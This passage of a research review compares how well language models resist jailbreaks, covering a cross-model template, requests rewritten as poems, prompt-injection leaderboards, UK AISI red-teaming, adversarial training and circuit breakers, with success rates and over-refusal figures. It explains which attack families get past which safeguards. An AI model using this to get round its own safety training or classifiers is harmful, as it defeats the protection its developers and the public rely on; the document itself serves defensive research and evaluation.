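On nine models from five developers, the template succeeded about 84% to 100% of the time. This is strong evidence of a common weakness, since the researcher hadn't adjusted the template for any of them. But newer models from all of these developers except DeepSeek resist it much better.

Reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, usually lowered the attack success rate. Kimi K3 identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in at least 86% of its reasoning traces. But reasoning raised the success rate for Grok 4 Fast and both Gemini 2.5 models. The Gemini models seemed to accept the request at once and use the extra reasoning to write a more detailed answer.

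The researcher also removed parts of the template one at a time. Removing one part lowered the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the weakened template still worked nearly half the time. Five of the six parts mattered a good deal to at least one model, though not to the same models. Removing a part also shortened the prompt, which could explain some of the effect. Still, this suggests that a cross-model jailbreak can combine several techniques, and different ones may be effective on different models, so it doesn't have to exploit one flaw that every model shares. If so, a developer that fixes the flaw in its own model may not help the others much.

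### Harmful requests written as poems

A much simpler attack, writing harmful requests as poems, also worked on many models. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 such poems by hand and sent each one once to each of 25 models from nine developers.

On average, the 20 poems drew unsafe answers from the 25 models 62% of the time. The two most effective poems worked on 21 models, and the least effective worked on six. No developer had more than five models in the test, so every poem worked on models from at least two developers. Results also varied widely by model, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave an unsafe answer to every poem, to GPT-5 nano, which gave none.

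Bisconti and colleagues give no success rates for the same 20 requests in prose, so the 62% doesn't show how much the verse contributed. In a second experiment, they measured this by having a language model turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety benchmark into verse and comparing the verse versions with the originals.

| Developer | ASR in prose | ASR in verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% |
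| Mistral AI | 22% | 71% |
| Google | 9% | 66% |
| Qwen | 6% | 62% |
| Moonshot AI | 6% | 52% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 12% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% |
| Anthropic | 2% | 5% |

Verse raised the average attack success rate for every developer, so the weakness is widespread. Its size varies widely, and one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, resisted verse slightly better than prose. "Universal" in the paper's title is therefore too strong for the best-defended systems. Within the GPT-5 and Claude families, the smallest models resisted best. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to understand the request in a poem, in which case their low rate reflects a lack of ability more than good safeguards.

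These rates aren't comparable with those for the template. Three open-weight models judged the answers by majority vote, under rules that counted a willing response as unsafe even if it gave no usable instructions. All three were also among the models tested. People checked 600 of the answers and mostly agreed with the judges. Since the same rules applied to every model, the gaps between developers are more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

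### What a low score can hide

A low ASR can be misleading. The template obtained only one harmful answer from Grok 4.5 in 358 attempts, and that answer was incomplete. But Timm and colleagues' attacks included hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the same model. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the total at 448, against 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Grok did much better than Gemini on the template test.

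Grok's low score may reflect a fix for this particular template. The researcher began reporting the template to the affected developers in September 2025, so some of them knew about it before the later tests. In autumn 2025, it worked on Grok 4 about as reliably as on any model, but when the researcher tested Grok 4 again, the template's success rate was 11%. Grok 4 was already on the market, so the improvement suggests that SpaceXAI added safeguards around the model, though the company hasn't confirmed a fix. Those safeguards may also cover more than this template. Grok's reasoning had begun to mention a biological-risk flag, which fits the disappearance of biological jailbreaks from Timm and colleagues' results.

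Other low scores on the template may also reflect a patch for that template rather than general robustness. Such a patch couldn't explain all of the results for Anthropic's models, which also did well against the poems and the 1,500 assembled attacks. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Muse Spark 1.1 weren't in either of the other two tests, so their low scores are weaker evidence of general robustness.

A model's weakest domain can depend on the attack. The template got Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its lowest reasoning setting, to fully answer 26 of 29 cyber requests, far more than in any other domain. In Timm and colleagues' random search, cyber took the most resources to break of the four domains in which Gemini failed. A developer that relied on only one of these tests could easily improve its safeguards in the wrong domain.

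Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, covers another kind of attack, prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page, that a model reads while working for someone else. According to iAfrica, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

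Google leads on prompt injection only months after one of its models did badly on jailbreaks. Both the models and the attacks had changed, so the comparison can't show whether Google's jailbreak safeguards also improved. A defence against instructions hidden in a web page has to distinguish them from the user's own, which doesn't stop a user who makes the harmful request directly. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which a test with one attempt per request wouldn't detect.

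### Why testers disagree about GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. In the week of 13 July, Timm and colleagues tried their 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak in any domain.

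The two results are compatible because the tests measured different things. Timm and colleagues used static attacks and scored the answers to individual chat requests, while UK AISI's testers could study each failure and revise the attack. OpenAI also gave UK AISI's testers information that ordinary attackers lack: the exact wording of its policy, the written reasoning of its safety monitor, and immediate feedback on how its classifiers had labelled each attempt. This access helps testers find flaws quickly, so "within hours" probably understates how long an outsider would need.

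Timing may matter too, because Timm and colleagues tested the system after several rounds of repair. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones.

The results for GPT-5.5 conflict in the same way. The Decoder reports that UK AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test. Timm and colleagues later found no universal jailbreak on that model either. OpenAI had again updated its safeguards between the two tests, and a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version. Neither case fully separates the effect of adaptive attacks from that of repairs.

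OpenAI's own automated search helps explain Sol's resistance. The company used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without a jailbreak. With blocking on, the rate was 10.0%, and it fell to 0% after further fixes. The jailbreak overcame the model's own refusals with almost no loss of ability, so nearly all the protection came from the safeguards around the model. The final 0% is again a result for one attack that OpenAI had already seen.

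Attackers can also automate adaptive search. In February 2026, the UK's AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues left out all adaptive attacks, including this one.

The static test is more relevant to transferred attacks, because they reach the target as fixed prompts. Sol's zero is good evidence that combinations of well-known techniques won't work on it unchanged. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks refined at length on another well-defended model, because the 1,500 attacks included none. OpenAI also doesn't say in its account whether UK AISI's jailbreaks worked on other developers' models. If they worked unchanged on Claude Fable 5, two of the best-defended systems would share a weakness that none of these public tests has found.

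### A common weakness with uneven protection

UK AISI has broken every system it has tested, but this doesn't establish how much weakness the systems share, because each may have required a different attack. The time required also varies a lot. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's testing, reported that breaking the latest models took about 30 minutes for some developers and about five hours for others. Jailbreaking a single model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories.

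These differences have little to do with how capable the models are. In a competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks. Davies credits targeted work by developers, such as separate classifiers and extra training. Consistent with this, the template worked every time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never on the three later Claude models, which have better safety training and, in some cases, external classifiers. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick almost always complied, while the system around Muse Spark 1.1 blocked 64% of the requests with reasoning off and all of them with reasoning on.

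The most plausible reading is that today's models still share many weaknesses, and that the safeguards around them determine how many an attacker can exploit. OpenAI's result with blocking turned off supports this, but it covers only one model and an attack found on that model. Tests of public services can't settle the question because they measure the model and its outer safeguards together. To compare the models directly, several developers would need to switch off their classifiers and run the same attacks.

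The evidence suggests that models are unevenly protected against existing static attacks. Many of these attacks work on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but all of them fail on the best-defended models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Every system has so far failed against skilled adaptive attackers, though it's unclear how often the same attack would beat more than one of the strongest systems.

Differences in how well models resist attacks offer little protection if an attacker can choose which model to use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that someone refused by one model will probably try several others. Strong safeguards on Claude or GPT then protect the public only to the extent that those models can give dangerous help that models with weaker safeguards can't.

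## Does adversarial training on one model's attacks stop attacks found elsewhere?

In adversarial training, developers usually generate attacks on the model they are training, but an attacker may find a jailbreak on a different model or use a method the developers never tried. Research on image classifiers showed in 2017 that good results against a model's own attacks can be misleading. Language models have a related problem, although it seems to depend more on the kind of attack than on its source model.

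### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, θ, to make its average error small. Adversarial training tries to make the error small on the worst version of each input that an attacker could produce:

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(x, y)</sub> [ max<sub>x′ ∈ N(x)</sub> L(f<sub>θ</sub>(x′), y) ]

Here *x* is an input, *y* is the correct answer, *f*<sub>θ</sub> is the model, and E is an average over the training data. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is, and *N*(*x*) is the set of altered inputs that the attacker may use. The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimum outside is the training.

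For an image classifier, *N*(*x*) usually contains every picture whose pixels all differ from the original by at most a small amount, ε. In one training step, a program calculates how a change in each pixel would affect the loss, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇<sub>x</sub> L(f<sub>θ</sub>(x), y))

The program then adjusts the weights so that the network is more likely to label the altered picture correctly. Altering the picture this way is a single-step attack. A stronger attack repeats the calculation many times with smaller changes, so training with it requires much more computation.

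Text needs a different method because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of harmful requests and a training method called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 adversarial suffixes like those that Zou and colleagues' search program finds. In each training step, it takes eight suffixes from the pool and improves them against the current model with five rounds of search. It then updates the weights to make the harmful answer less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while training on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. Every 50 steps, it replaces a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

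Latent adversarial training avoids the search for words by attacking the model's internal activity. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat the model as two functions: *f* turns text into internal activity, and *g* turns that activity into an answer. The attack adds a change δ, of limited size, to the activity:

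min<sub>θ</sub> Σ L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

In each step, the program looks for a δ that pushes the model towards a harmful answer, then trains the model to give the harmless answer *y* despite it. This takes much less computation than searching for suffixes, but the altered activity may not correspond to any text a user could type.

### Image classifiers trained on their own attacks

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) tested an Inception v3 network adversarially trained on single-step attacks. Direct attacks made it mislabel 26.6% of images, compared with 69.6% for an ordinary Inception v3. Earlier work had concluded that this protection should extend to transferred attacks.

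Adversarial training on one network's attacks mostly did not stop attacks computed on other networks. The defended network had error rates of 35% to 36% on attacks computed on four other networks, higher than on attacks computed on itself. The training lowered the error rate on attacks from one of the four, Inception v4, only from 43.8% to 36.3%. A developer who tested the network only on its own attacks would have reported an improvement of 43 percentage points, but the improvement against Inception v4's attacks was less than 8 points.

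The problem comes from using a weak attack to create the altered images for training. Training can then lower the measured loss either by making the network classify those images correctly or by making the attack less able to find harmful alterations. If the loss changes very unevenly around an image, a single calculation of its slope may point the attack in a useless direction, even though harmful alterations still exist nearby.

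Two results suggest this happened. Attacks computed on the defended network were weaker even against undefended networks, causing an error rate of 31.1% on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for attacks computed on an ordinary Inception v3. When Tramèr and colleagues moved each image slightly at random before computing the attack, the defended network's error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%.

Their solution, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the training attacks from other networks whose weights stay fixed. Training can't weaken those attacks because they don't depend on the weights being trained. The table gives error rates, and its last column shows the worst of 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training.

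| Network and training attacks | Unaltered images | Single-step attack on itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, none | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, its own | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, its own and two fixed networks' | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, its own and three fixed networks' | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, none | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
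| Inception ResNet v2, its own | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, its own and two fixed networks' | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Training on attacks from other networks gave much better protection against transferred attacks, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Adding a third fixed network gave almost no further protection and made Inception v3 much weaker against attacks generated on itself, because fewer of its training examples were of that kind. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the benefit came mainly from generating attacks separately from the network being trained, and less from their variety.

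This is good evidence that training on attacks from a few source models can protect against attacks from others. But every attack in the test obeyed the same limit on pixel changes, and the paper's theoretical guarantee covers future attacks only if they aren't much stronger on average than those used in training. Someone with full access to the network could still defeat it with multi-step attacks.

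### Using transferred attacks to find hidden weaknesses

Researchers call this problem gradient masking, because the defence hides the slope, or gradient, that an attacker would follow. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified three types and developed ways around each of them. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put a number on the general problem:

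obscurity = true worst-case error − error found by a particular attack

A defence with high obscurity has many weaknesses that the chosen attack misses. Researchers usually can't calculate the true worst case, but a stronger attack gives a lower limit on how bad it is.

A transferred attack can reveal some of this hidden weakness because the attacker computes it on a source model whose gradients are still useful. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend transferred attacks as a routine check. Since an attacker with full access to a model can do everything an outsider can, direct attacks should succeed at least as often as transferred ones. If they don't, the defended model's gradients are probably misleading the direct attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest comparing the two attacks on each input, with a source model as similar as possible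 to the defended one, such as the same network without its defence. They also warn against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it.

Withstanding transferred attacks doesn't prove that a defence is sound. One system placed a filter in front of an image classifier to remove adversarial changes, and won a 2017 competition in which the attackers had no access to the defended models. Uesato and colleagues found that it kept 75% accuracy against attacks transferred from the unfiltered classifier. When they attacked the filter and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. The transferred attacks had failed because the filter made the defended system too different from the source model.

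Adversarial training did better in the same study when it used a strong, repeated attack. The defended network was 47% accurate under the usual gradient-based attack and 51% accurate under one that doesn't use the model's gradients. Only 0.2% of images withstood the gradient-based attack but not the gradient-free one. So adversarial training doesn't inevitably leave hidden weaknesses, but avoiding them requires a strong training attack, which takes a lot of computation for a language model. R2D2 took 16 hours on eight high-end processors for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

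### R2D2 against familiar and unfamiliar attacks

Mazeika and colleagues measured the effect of R2D2 by comparing their model with Zephyr 7B, an ordinary chatbot made from the same base model. The table gives attack success rates on *HarmBench*'s standard requests, which come without a background document.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Suffixes optimised on the model under attack | 90.5% | 0.0% |
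| Suffixes optimised on four other models | 78.6% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | 83.4% | 5.2% |
| Templates improved by an evolutionary search | 97.5% | 10.5% |
| Persuasive rewording | 31.1% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting by another language model | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| Branching search by another language model | 83.0% | 76.5% |
| The same branching search, run against GPT-4 | 88.4% | 66.8% |

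R2D2 blocked every suffix tested, including those found on other models. The transferred suffixes worked well on Zephyr, so poor transfer is unlikely to explain their failure on R2D2. For suffixes, R2D2 passes the kind of check that Carlini and colleagues recommend.

Attacks in which another language model rewrites the request, by contrast, succeeded nearly as often on R2D2 as on Zephyr. It made little difference whether the attacker had developed them on R2D2 or on GPT-4. R2D2's training therefore seems to have generalised well across source models but unevenly across attack families. It helped greatly against templates but hardly at all against rewriting, though neither was in the training. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may need to include several kinds of attack.

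### Training on more than one kind of attack

*MixAT* (2025) uses 40 harmful requests to compare several versions of adversarial training on Zephyr models. One version trains on persuasive rewordings of harmful requests. The paper's own method, also called MixAT, uses these rewordings too, but makes small changes to their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. It therefore trains on inputs close to each rewording, including some that don't correspond to real text.

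In the table, "any attack" is the share of requests for which the plain request or at least one of six attacks succeeded. The last column is the share of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Training attacks | Suffixes | Persuasion | Repeated rewriting | Any attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 1.2% |
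| Suffixes (R2D2) | 0.0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Persuasion | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 6.0% |
| Internal activity, milder version | 45.0% | 62.5% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 6.8% |
| Internal activity, stricter version | 20.0% | 30.0% | 27.5% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Persuasion and embeddings (MixAT) | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 26.0% |
| MixAT with some suffixes | 2.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 43.6% |

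The model trained on suffix attacks blocks almost all of them, but persuasion attacks succeed against it more than half the time. The reverse is true of the model trained on persuasion attacks. A developer who tested either model only on the kind of attack it was trained on would greatly overestimate its protection.

MixAT shows that adversarial training can protect against attacks it didn't include. It cut the success rate of suffix attacks from 85% to 12.5% without training on any, and it almost eliminated rewriting attacks. The method also worked on other models, with "any attack" rates of 25% on Llama 3 8B, 15% on Qwen 2.5 14B and 7.5% on Qwen 2.5 32B. Adding suffixes to the training reduced the remaining risk but made training cost about eight times as much.

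These percentages are imprecise, because one request out of 40 is worth 2.5 points and the attacks are partly random. Repeated rewriting succeeded 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the time in three runs against the same model, which had been trained on embedding changes alone. R2D2's rate of 7.5% for that attack is far below the 57.5% that Mazeika and colleagues found. The results for latent adversarial training may understate how well the method works. The *MixAT* researchers had difficulty tuning it, and a Llama 3 model released by the method's developers did much better than the one the *MixAT* researchers trained.

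*MixAT* also tests transfer directly, by trying attacks developed on three versions of Zephyr against defended versions of Zephyr and Llama 3. Most of these attacks worked less well than attacks made for the target, and none succeeded more than 2.5% of the time on a model trained with MixAT. This supports the finding from image classifiers that adversarial training can protect against attacks developed on other models.

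There was one worrying exception. The table shows how often attacks from two versions of Zephyr succeeded on Llama 3, with and without training on embedding changes.

| Source model and attack | Llama 3, no added defence | Llama 3, trained on embedding changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Zephyr, repeated rewriting | 20.0% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary Zephyr, branching search | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Zephyr trained on embedding changes, repeated rewriting | 22.5% | 45.0% |
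| Zephyr trained on embedding changes, branching search | 22.5% | 47.5% |

Attacks from a source model with the same defence succeeded about twice as often on the defended Llama 3 as on the undefended one. This is weak evidence, because the test used few requests and only one pair of models. But it suggests that giving two models the same training can also give them a common weakness, which tests using only attacks from undefended models could miss.

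In another experiment, the researchers generated all of MixAT's training attacks on the original model instead of updating them as the model changed. The "any attack" rate roughly doubled, to 25% on Zephyr and 52.5% on Llama 3. This result is consistent with the success of fixed networks in ensemble adversarial training, because Tramèr and colleagues also used new attacks on the network being trained, which this version of MixAT lacked.

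### Recent attempts to cover unfamiliar attacks

*CHASE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to train an attacker that rewrites requests without starting from a template. The paper reports that training against this attacker protects a model more broadly than training against fixed templates. It attributes this to the attacker's free search, which arrives at a few basic ways of framing a request that also appear in many published attacks. If apparently different attack families share these framings, that would explain why some defences generalise across them. *CHASE* also says that earlier methods generally trained and tested on the same attack family, but Mazeika and colleagues tested R2D2 on many others.

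A different result comes from *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence that learns to select and rescale a few attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words to one another. The study trained separate versions on different types of harmful example.

| Training examples | Attacks rejected | Harmless requests passed | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests only | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
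| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| Optimised suffixes only | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |

The version of *AttentionSwitch* trained only on plain harmful requests did about as well as the one trained on everything, including jailbreaks. *AttentionSwitch* isn't adversarial training in the usual sense, and an average can hide one attack family that succeeds much more often than the rest. Still, the result challenges the idea that a defence must be trained on many kinds of attack to resist them. Which parts of the model the training changes may matter more.

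Neither paper settles whether these defences would resist an attacker who adapts to them. Carlini and colleagues' advice applies here too, because withstanding a variety of existing attacks is weaker evidence than withstanding a serious attempt to break the particular defence.

### New requests and new topics

A defence might block every kind of attack on the requests it was trained with and still fail on other harmful requests. *MixAT* tested this by repeating some attacks on 40 harmful requests from another collection, XSTest. Against R2D2, repeated rewriting succeeded on 87.5% of the XSTest requests, up from 7.5% of the original ones and close to the 90% for an undefended model. The branching search succeeded on 62.5%, up from 15%.

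Only one of the five other defended models in this comparison also did much worse on the new requests. It had been trained briefly on embedding changes alone, and the success rate of repeated rewriting against it rose from 25% to 50%. Against the model trained on persuasion, that rate fell from 32.5% on the original requests to 2.5% on the new ones. MixAT blocked every attack on both sets of requests, although the comparison didn't include suffix attacks. The two sets differ in both wording and topic, so we can't tell from these results which difference caused R2D2's failure.

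Compliance can also depend on the form of a request. Mazeika and colleagues included requests that come with a background document, such as information about the person the user wants to target. Without any jailbreak, R2D2 complied with 1% of standard requests but 48% of these contextual ones, while Zephyr complied with 83% and 86%. R2D2's training to refuse simple harmful requests therefore did not reliably extend to requests with the same kind of intent in a more realistic setting.

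Two papers treat narrow coverage as a weakness of latent adversarial training. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes it to the limited range of harmful behaviours in the training examples and proposes an attack that doesn't need a specific harmful answer as its target. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) goes further by training on desirable personality traits, without any harmful topics. It reports robustness comparable to that of latent adversarial training with about a thousandth as many examples.

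The personality result is the better evidence that protection can extend to harmful topics absent from training, because its training included no harmful topics. But performing comparably to latent adversarial training isn't a very high standard, since that method's results vary so much. Developers would learn more by training a model only on cyber requests, for instance, and then attacking it with biological ones.

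The evidence that adversarial training protects a model is therefore strongest for familiar kinds of attack found on other models. It is mixed for unfamiliar kinds, where MixAT is the most convincing positive result, and weakest for new harm topics. Most of the detailed results come from small open models, many of them several years old, so they don't show how well adversarial training works in today's leading commercial models.

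### The cost in refused harmless requests

A model that refuses everything would stop every attack, so these results mean little without a measure of over-refusal. R2D2 at first seemed to lose little usefulness, scoring 6.0 out of 10 on a test of general conversation, compared with 6.5 for a similar chatbot. But it refused two thirds of the harmless XSTest requests, which resemble dangerous ones, a problem the conversation test had mostly missed.

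MixAT had stronger results on larger models, but it also made them refuse many more harmless requests. After training, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B each refused 60% of the harmless requests in XSTest, and Qwen 2.5 32B refused 53%. Before training, all three had refused 2% or fewer. Few developers could accept this in a product for the general public, even though ordinary users would see fewer refusals because XSTest deliberately uses difficult cases.

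The rate of unnecessary refusals doesn't seem to be fixed, however. In *MixAT*, three training runs of Zephyr that differed only in random seed produced models that refused 12%, 26% and 37% of harmless requests. For each model, at least one of two attacks succeeded on 12.5% of harmful requests. Another version, which used reworded requests throughout its training, refused only 6% of harmless requests and had the same 12.5% attack success rate. A developer could train several versions and keep the one with the fewest unnecessary refusals, as long as they then tested that version on new requests.

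Over-refusal can also affect some users much more than others. The model in *CHASE* tends to refuse harmless requests that involve fiction, role-play or games, because many jailbreaks use the same framings. The paper presents this as a sign that the defence has learned something useful about attacks. That may be true, but the model could still refuse a novelist's ordinary request for a crime scene.

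## Do circuit breakers hold against attacks developed on other models?

Adversarial training needs examples of attacks and protects most reliably against similar ones. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed training on harmful answers instead of attacks. This defence, called circuit breakers, has stopped most of the attacks developed on other models that researchers have tried on it, but those attacks come from only two families. Skilled people and adaptive programs have broken it when they could work on it directly.

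### Training a circuit breaker

The method starts with two copies of a model. One stays fixed, and the other gets a small set of extra trainable weights. Training then uses two collections of text.

The circuit breaker set contains harmful text. Zou and colleagues had a model without safeguards write short harmful requests and answers to them, then removed any that closely resembled the *HarmBench* requests they planned to test on. They kept only the answers because Llama 3 would normally refuse the requests, and its internal activity would then reflect a refusal instead of a harmful answer.

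The retain set contains text that the model should handle as before, such as ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For Llama 3, it also includes refusals, so that training doesn't damage the model's ability to refuse.

Each set has its own loss:

L<sub>reroute</sub> = max(0, cos(**h**<sub>old</sub>, **h**<sub>new</sub>))

L<sub>retain</sub> = ‖**r**<sub>old</sub> − **r**<sub>new</sub>‖

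Here **h** is a model's internal activity on harmful text, **r** is its activity on retained text, and "old" and "new" refer to the fixed and trained copies. The cosine is 1 when two activities point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The first loss pushes the new model's activity on harmful text away from the old model's, and the cut-off at zero stops the push once the two are at right angles. The second loss is the distance between the old and new activity on retained text, which training minimizes.

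The total loss at step *t* of *T* is:

L = α(1 − *t*/2*T*) · L<sub>reroute</sub> + α(*t*/2*T*) · L<sub>retain</sub>

where α is a constant. Training begins by concentrating on the harmful text, and by the last step it gives the two losses equal weight.

Suppose internal activity consists of two numbers and α is 10. The old model's activity on a harmful sentence is (3, 4). Halfway through training, the new model's activity on that sentence is (4, 3), so the cosine is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96. Its activity on a harmless sentence has moved from (1, 2) to (1, 2.4), a distance of 0.4. The total loss is 7.5 × 0.96 + 2.5 × 0.4 = 8.2.

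Further training might move the harmful activity to (4, −3). The cosine is then (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, and the first loss is 0. Moving on to (0, −5) would lower the cosine to −0.8 but leave this loss at 0, so the loss does not push the activity that far. If the harmless activity also returns to (1, 2), the total loss is 0.

The later parts of the model receive activity that no longer supports the harmful answer, and the output often turns into gibberish. In one example, Zou and colleagues supplied the opening of a harmful answer, and the model's activity changed sharply before it wrote anything itself. Training took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on one high-end processor, far less than R2D2 needed.

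### Why the source of an attack shouldn't matter

Many different prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, but Zou and colleagues argue that the internal activity needed to write it doesn't depend on which prompt the attacker used. If they are right, a developer needs to cover the kinds of harmful output a model could produce, which is a much smaller task than covering every possible attack. The attacker also has to keep control through all of the many steps it takes to write an answer.

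This reasoning applies to transferred attacks. A circuit breaker should respond to what the target model starts to write, even if the attacker developed the prompt on another model.

The defence still depends on its training data. When Zou and colleagues trained separate circuit breakers on six categories of harm, each worked best on its own category. Those trained on broad categories, such as illegal activities, protected better against other harms than those trained on narrow ones, such as cybercrime. The training data contained no known attacks, but they chose the method's settings by testing it on known attacks from *HarmBench*'s validation set, so these had some influence on the defence.

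### The original tests

Zou and colleagues applied the method to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The table gives attack success rates for some of their tests, with R2D2 for comparison.

| Attack | Mistral | R2D2 | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Templates written by people | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
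| Suffixes optimised on the model | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Repeated rewriting | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Branching search run against GPT-4 | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The branching search is the clearest case of a transferred attack, because *HarmBench* developed the search's prompts on GPT-4. Circuit breakers cut its success rate by about 80% on Mistral and 88% on Llama 3, though about one in six of the transferred prompts still worked on Mistral. R2D2, which was trained on suffix attacks, did much worse against the same search. This difference supports the idea that training on harmful output generalises better than training on one kind of attack.

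Circuit breakers seemed to have only a small effect on normal use. Scores on a test of general conversation fell by less than 1%. On 500 ordinary user requests, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. Zou and colleagues also built Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other controls on internal activity. Attacks on Cygnet had a 0% success rate in every test but one.

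### From text to images

Attacks can use images as well as text. Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers into a version of Mistral that accepts images, using harmful examples of both images and text. Optimised images made the undefended model comply with 91.0% of harmful requests, compared with 14.3% for the model with circuit breakers. A written instruction to avoid harmful answers did not help against the same attack, which succeeded 96.2% of the time.

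In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test by using images to attack a model whose circuit breakers were trained only on text. The model was Meta's Chameleon 7B, which converts pictures and words into a single shared vocabulary. They developed new attacks on the defended model, one for each of 80 harmful requests. Image attacks succeeded 0.0% or 3.8% of the time, depending on the version, down from about 70% without the defence. The success rate of text suffixes fell from 63.8% to 10.0%.

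Training on text therefore protected Chameleon at least as well against images as against text, as one would expect if circuit breakers respond to the model's answer rather than the form of the attack. But this result covers only transfer between types of input within one model. On an undefended version of Llama 3 that accepts images, the images made for Chameleon raised the success rate only from 8.8% to 10.0%, while the best text suffix raised it to 41.3%.

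### Attacks from 19 other models

Wertheizer and colleagues ran the most direct test of circuit breakers against transferred attacks. They optimised 100 suffixes on each of 19 other models and tried them on Mistral and Llama 3 with circuit breakers they had trained themselves.

On Mistral, the transferred attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time, down from about 36% without a defence. Attacks optimised on the defended model did little better, at 2%. On Llama 3, both rates were 0%, but this is much weaker evidence because the paper's other results suggest that suffixes worked only about 1% of the time on that model even without a defence.

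The protection had a serious side effect that the original tests had mostly missed. When Wertheizer and colleagues gave the models harmless requests that sound dangerous, 22.1% of Mistral's answers and 77.1% of Llama 3's were gibberish. Llama 3's refusal rate on these requests fell by 48.6 percentage points, presumably because it was producing gibberish where it had once refused. A test that counted only refusals would have shown this as a large improvement.

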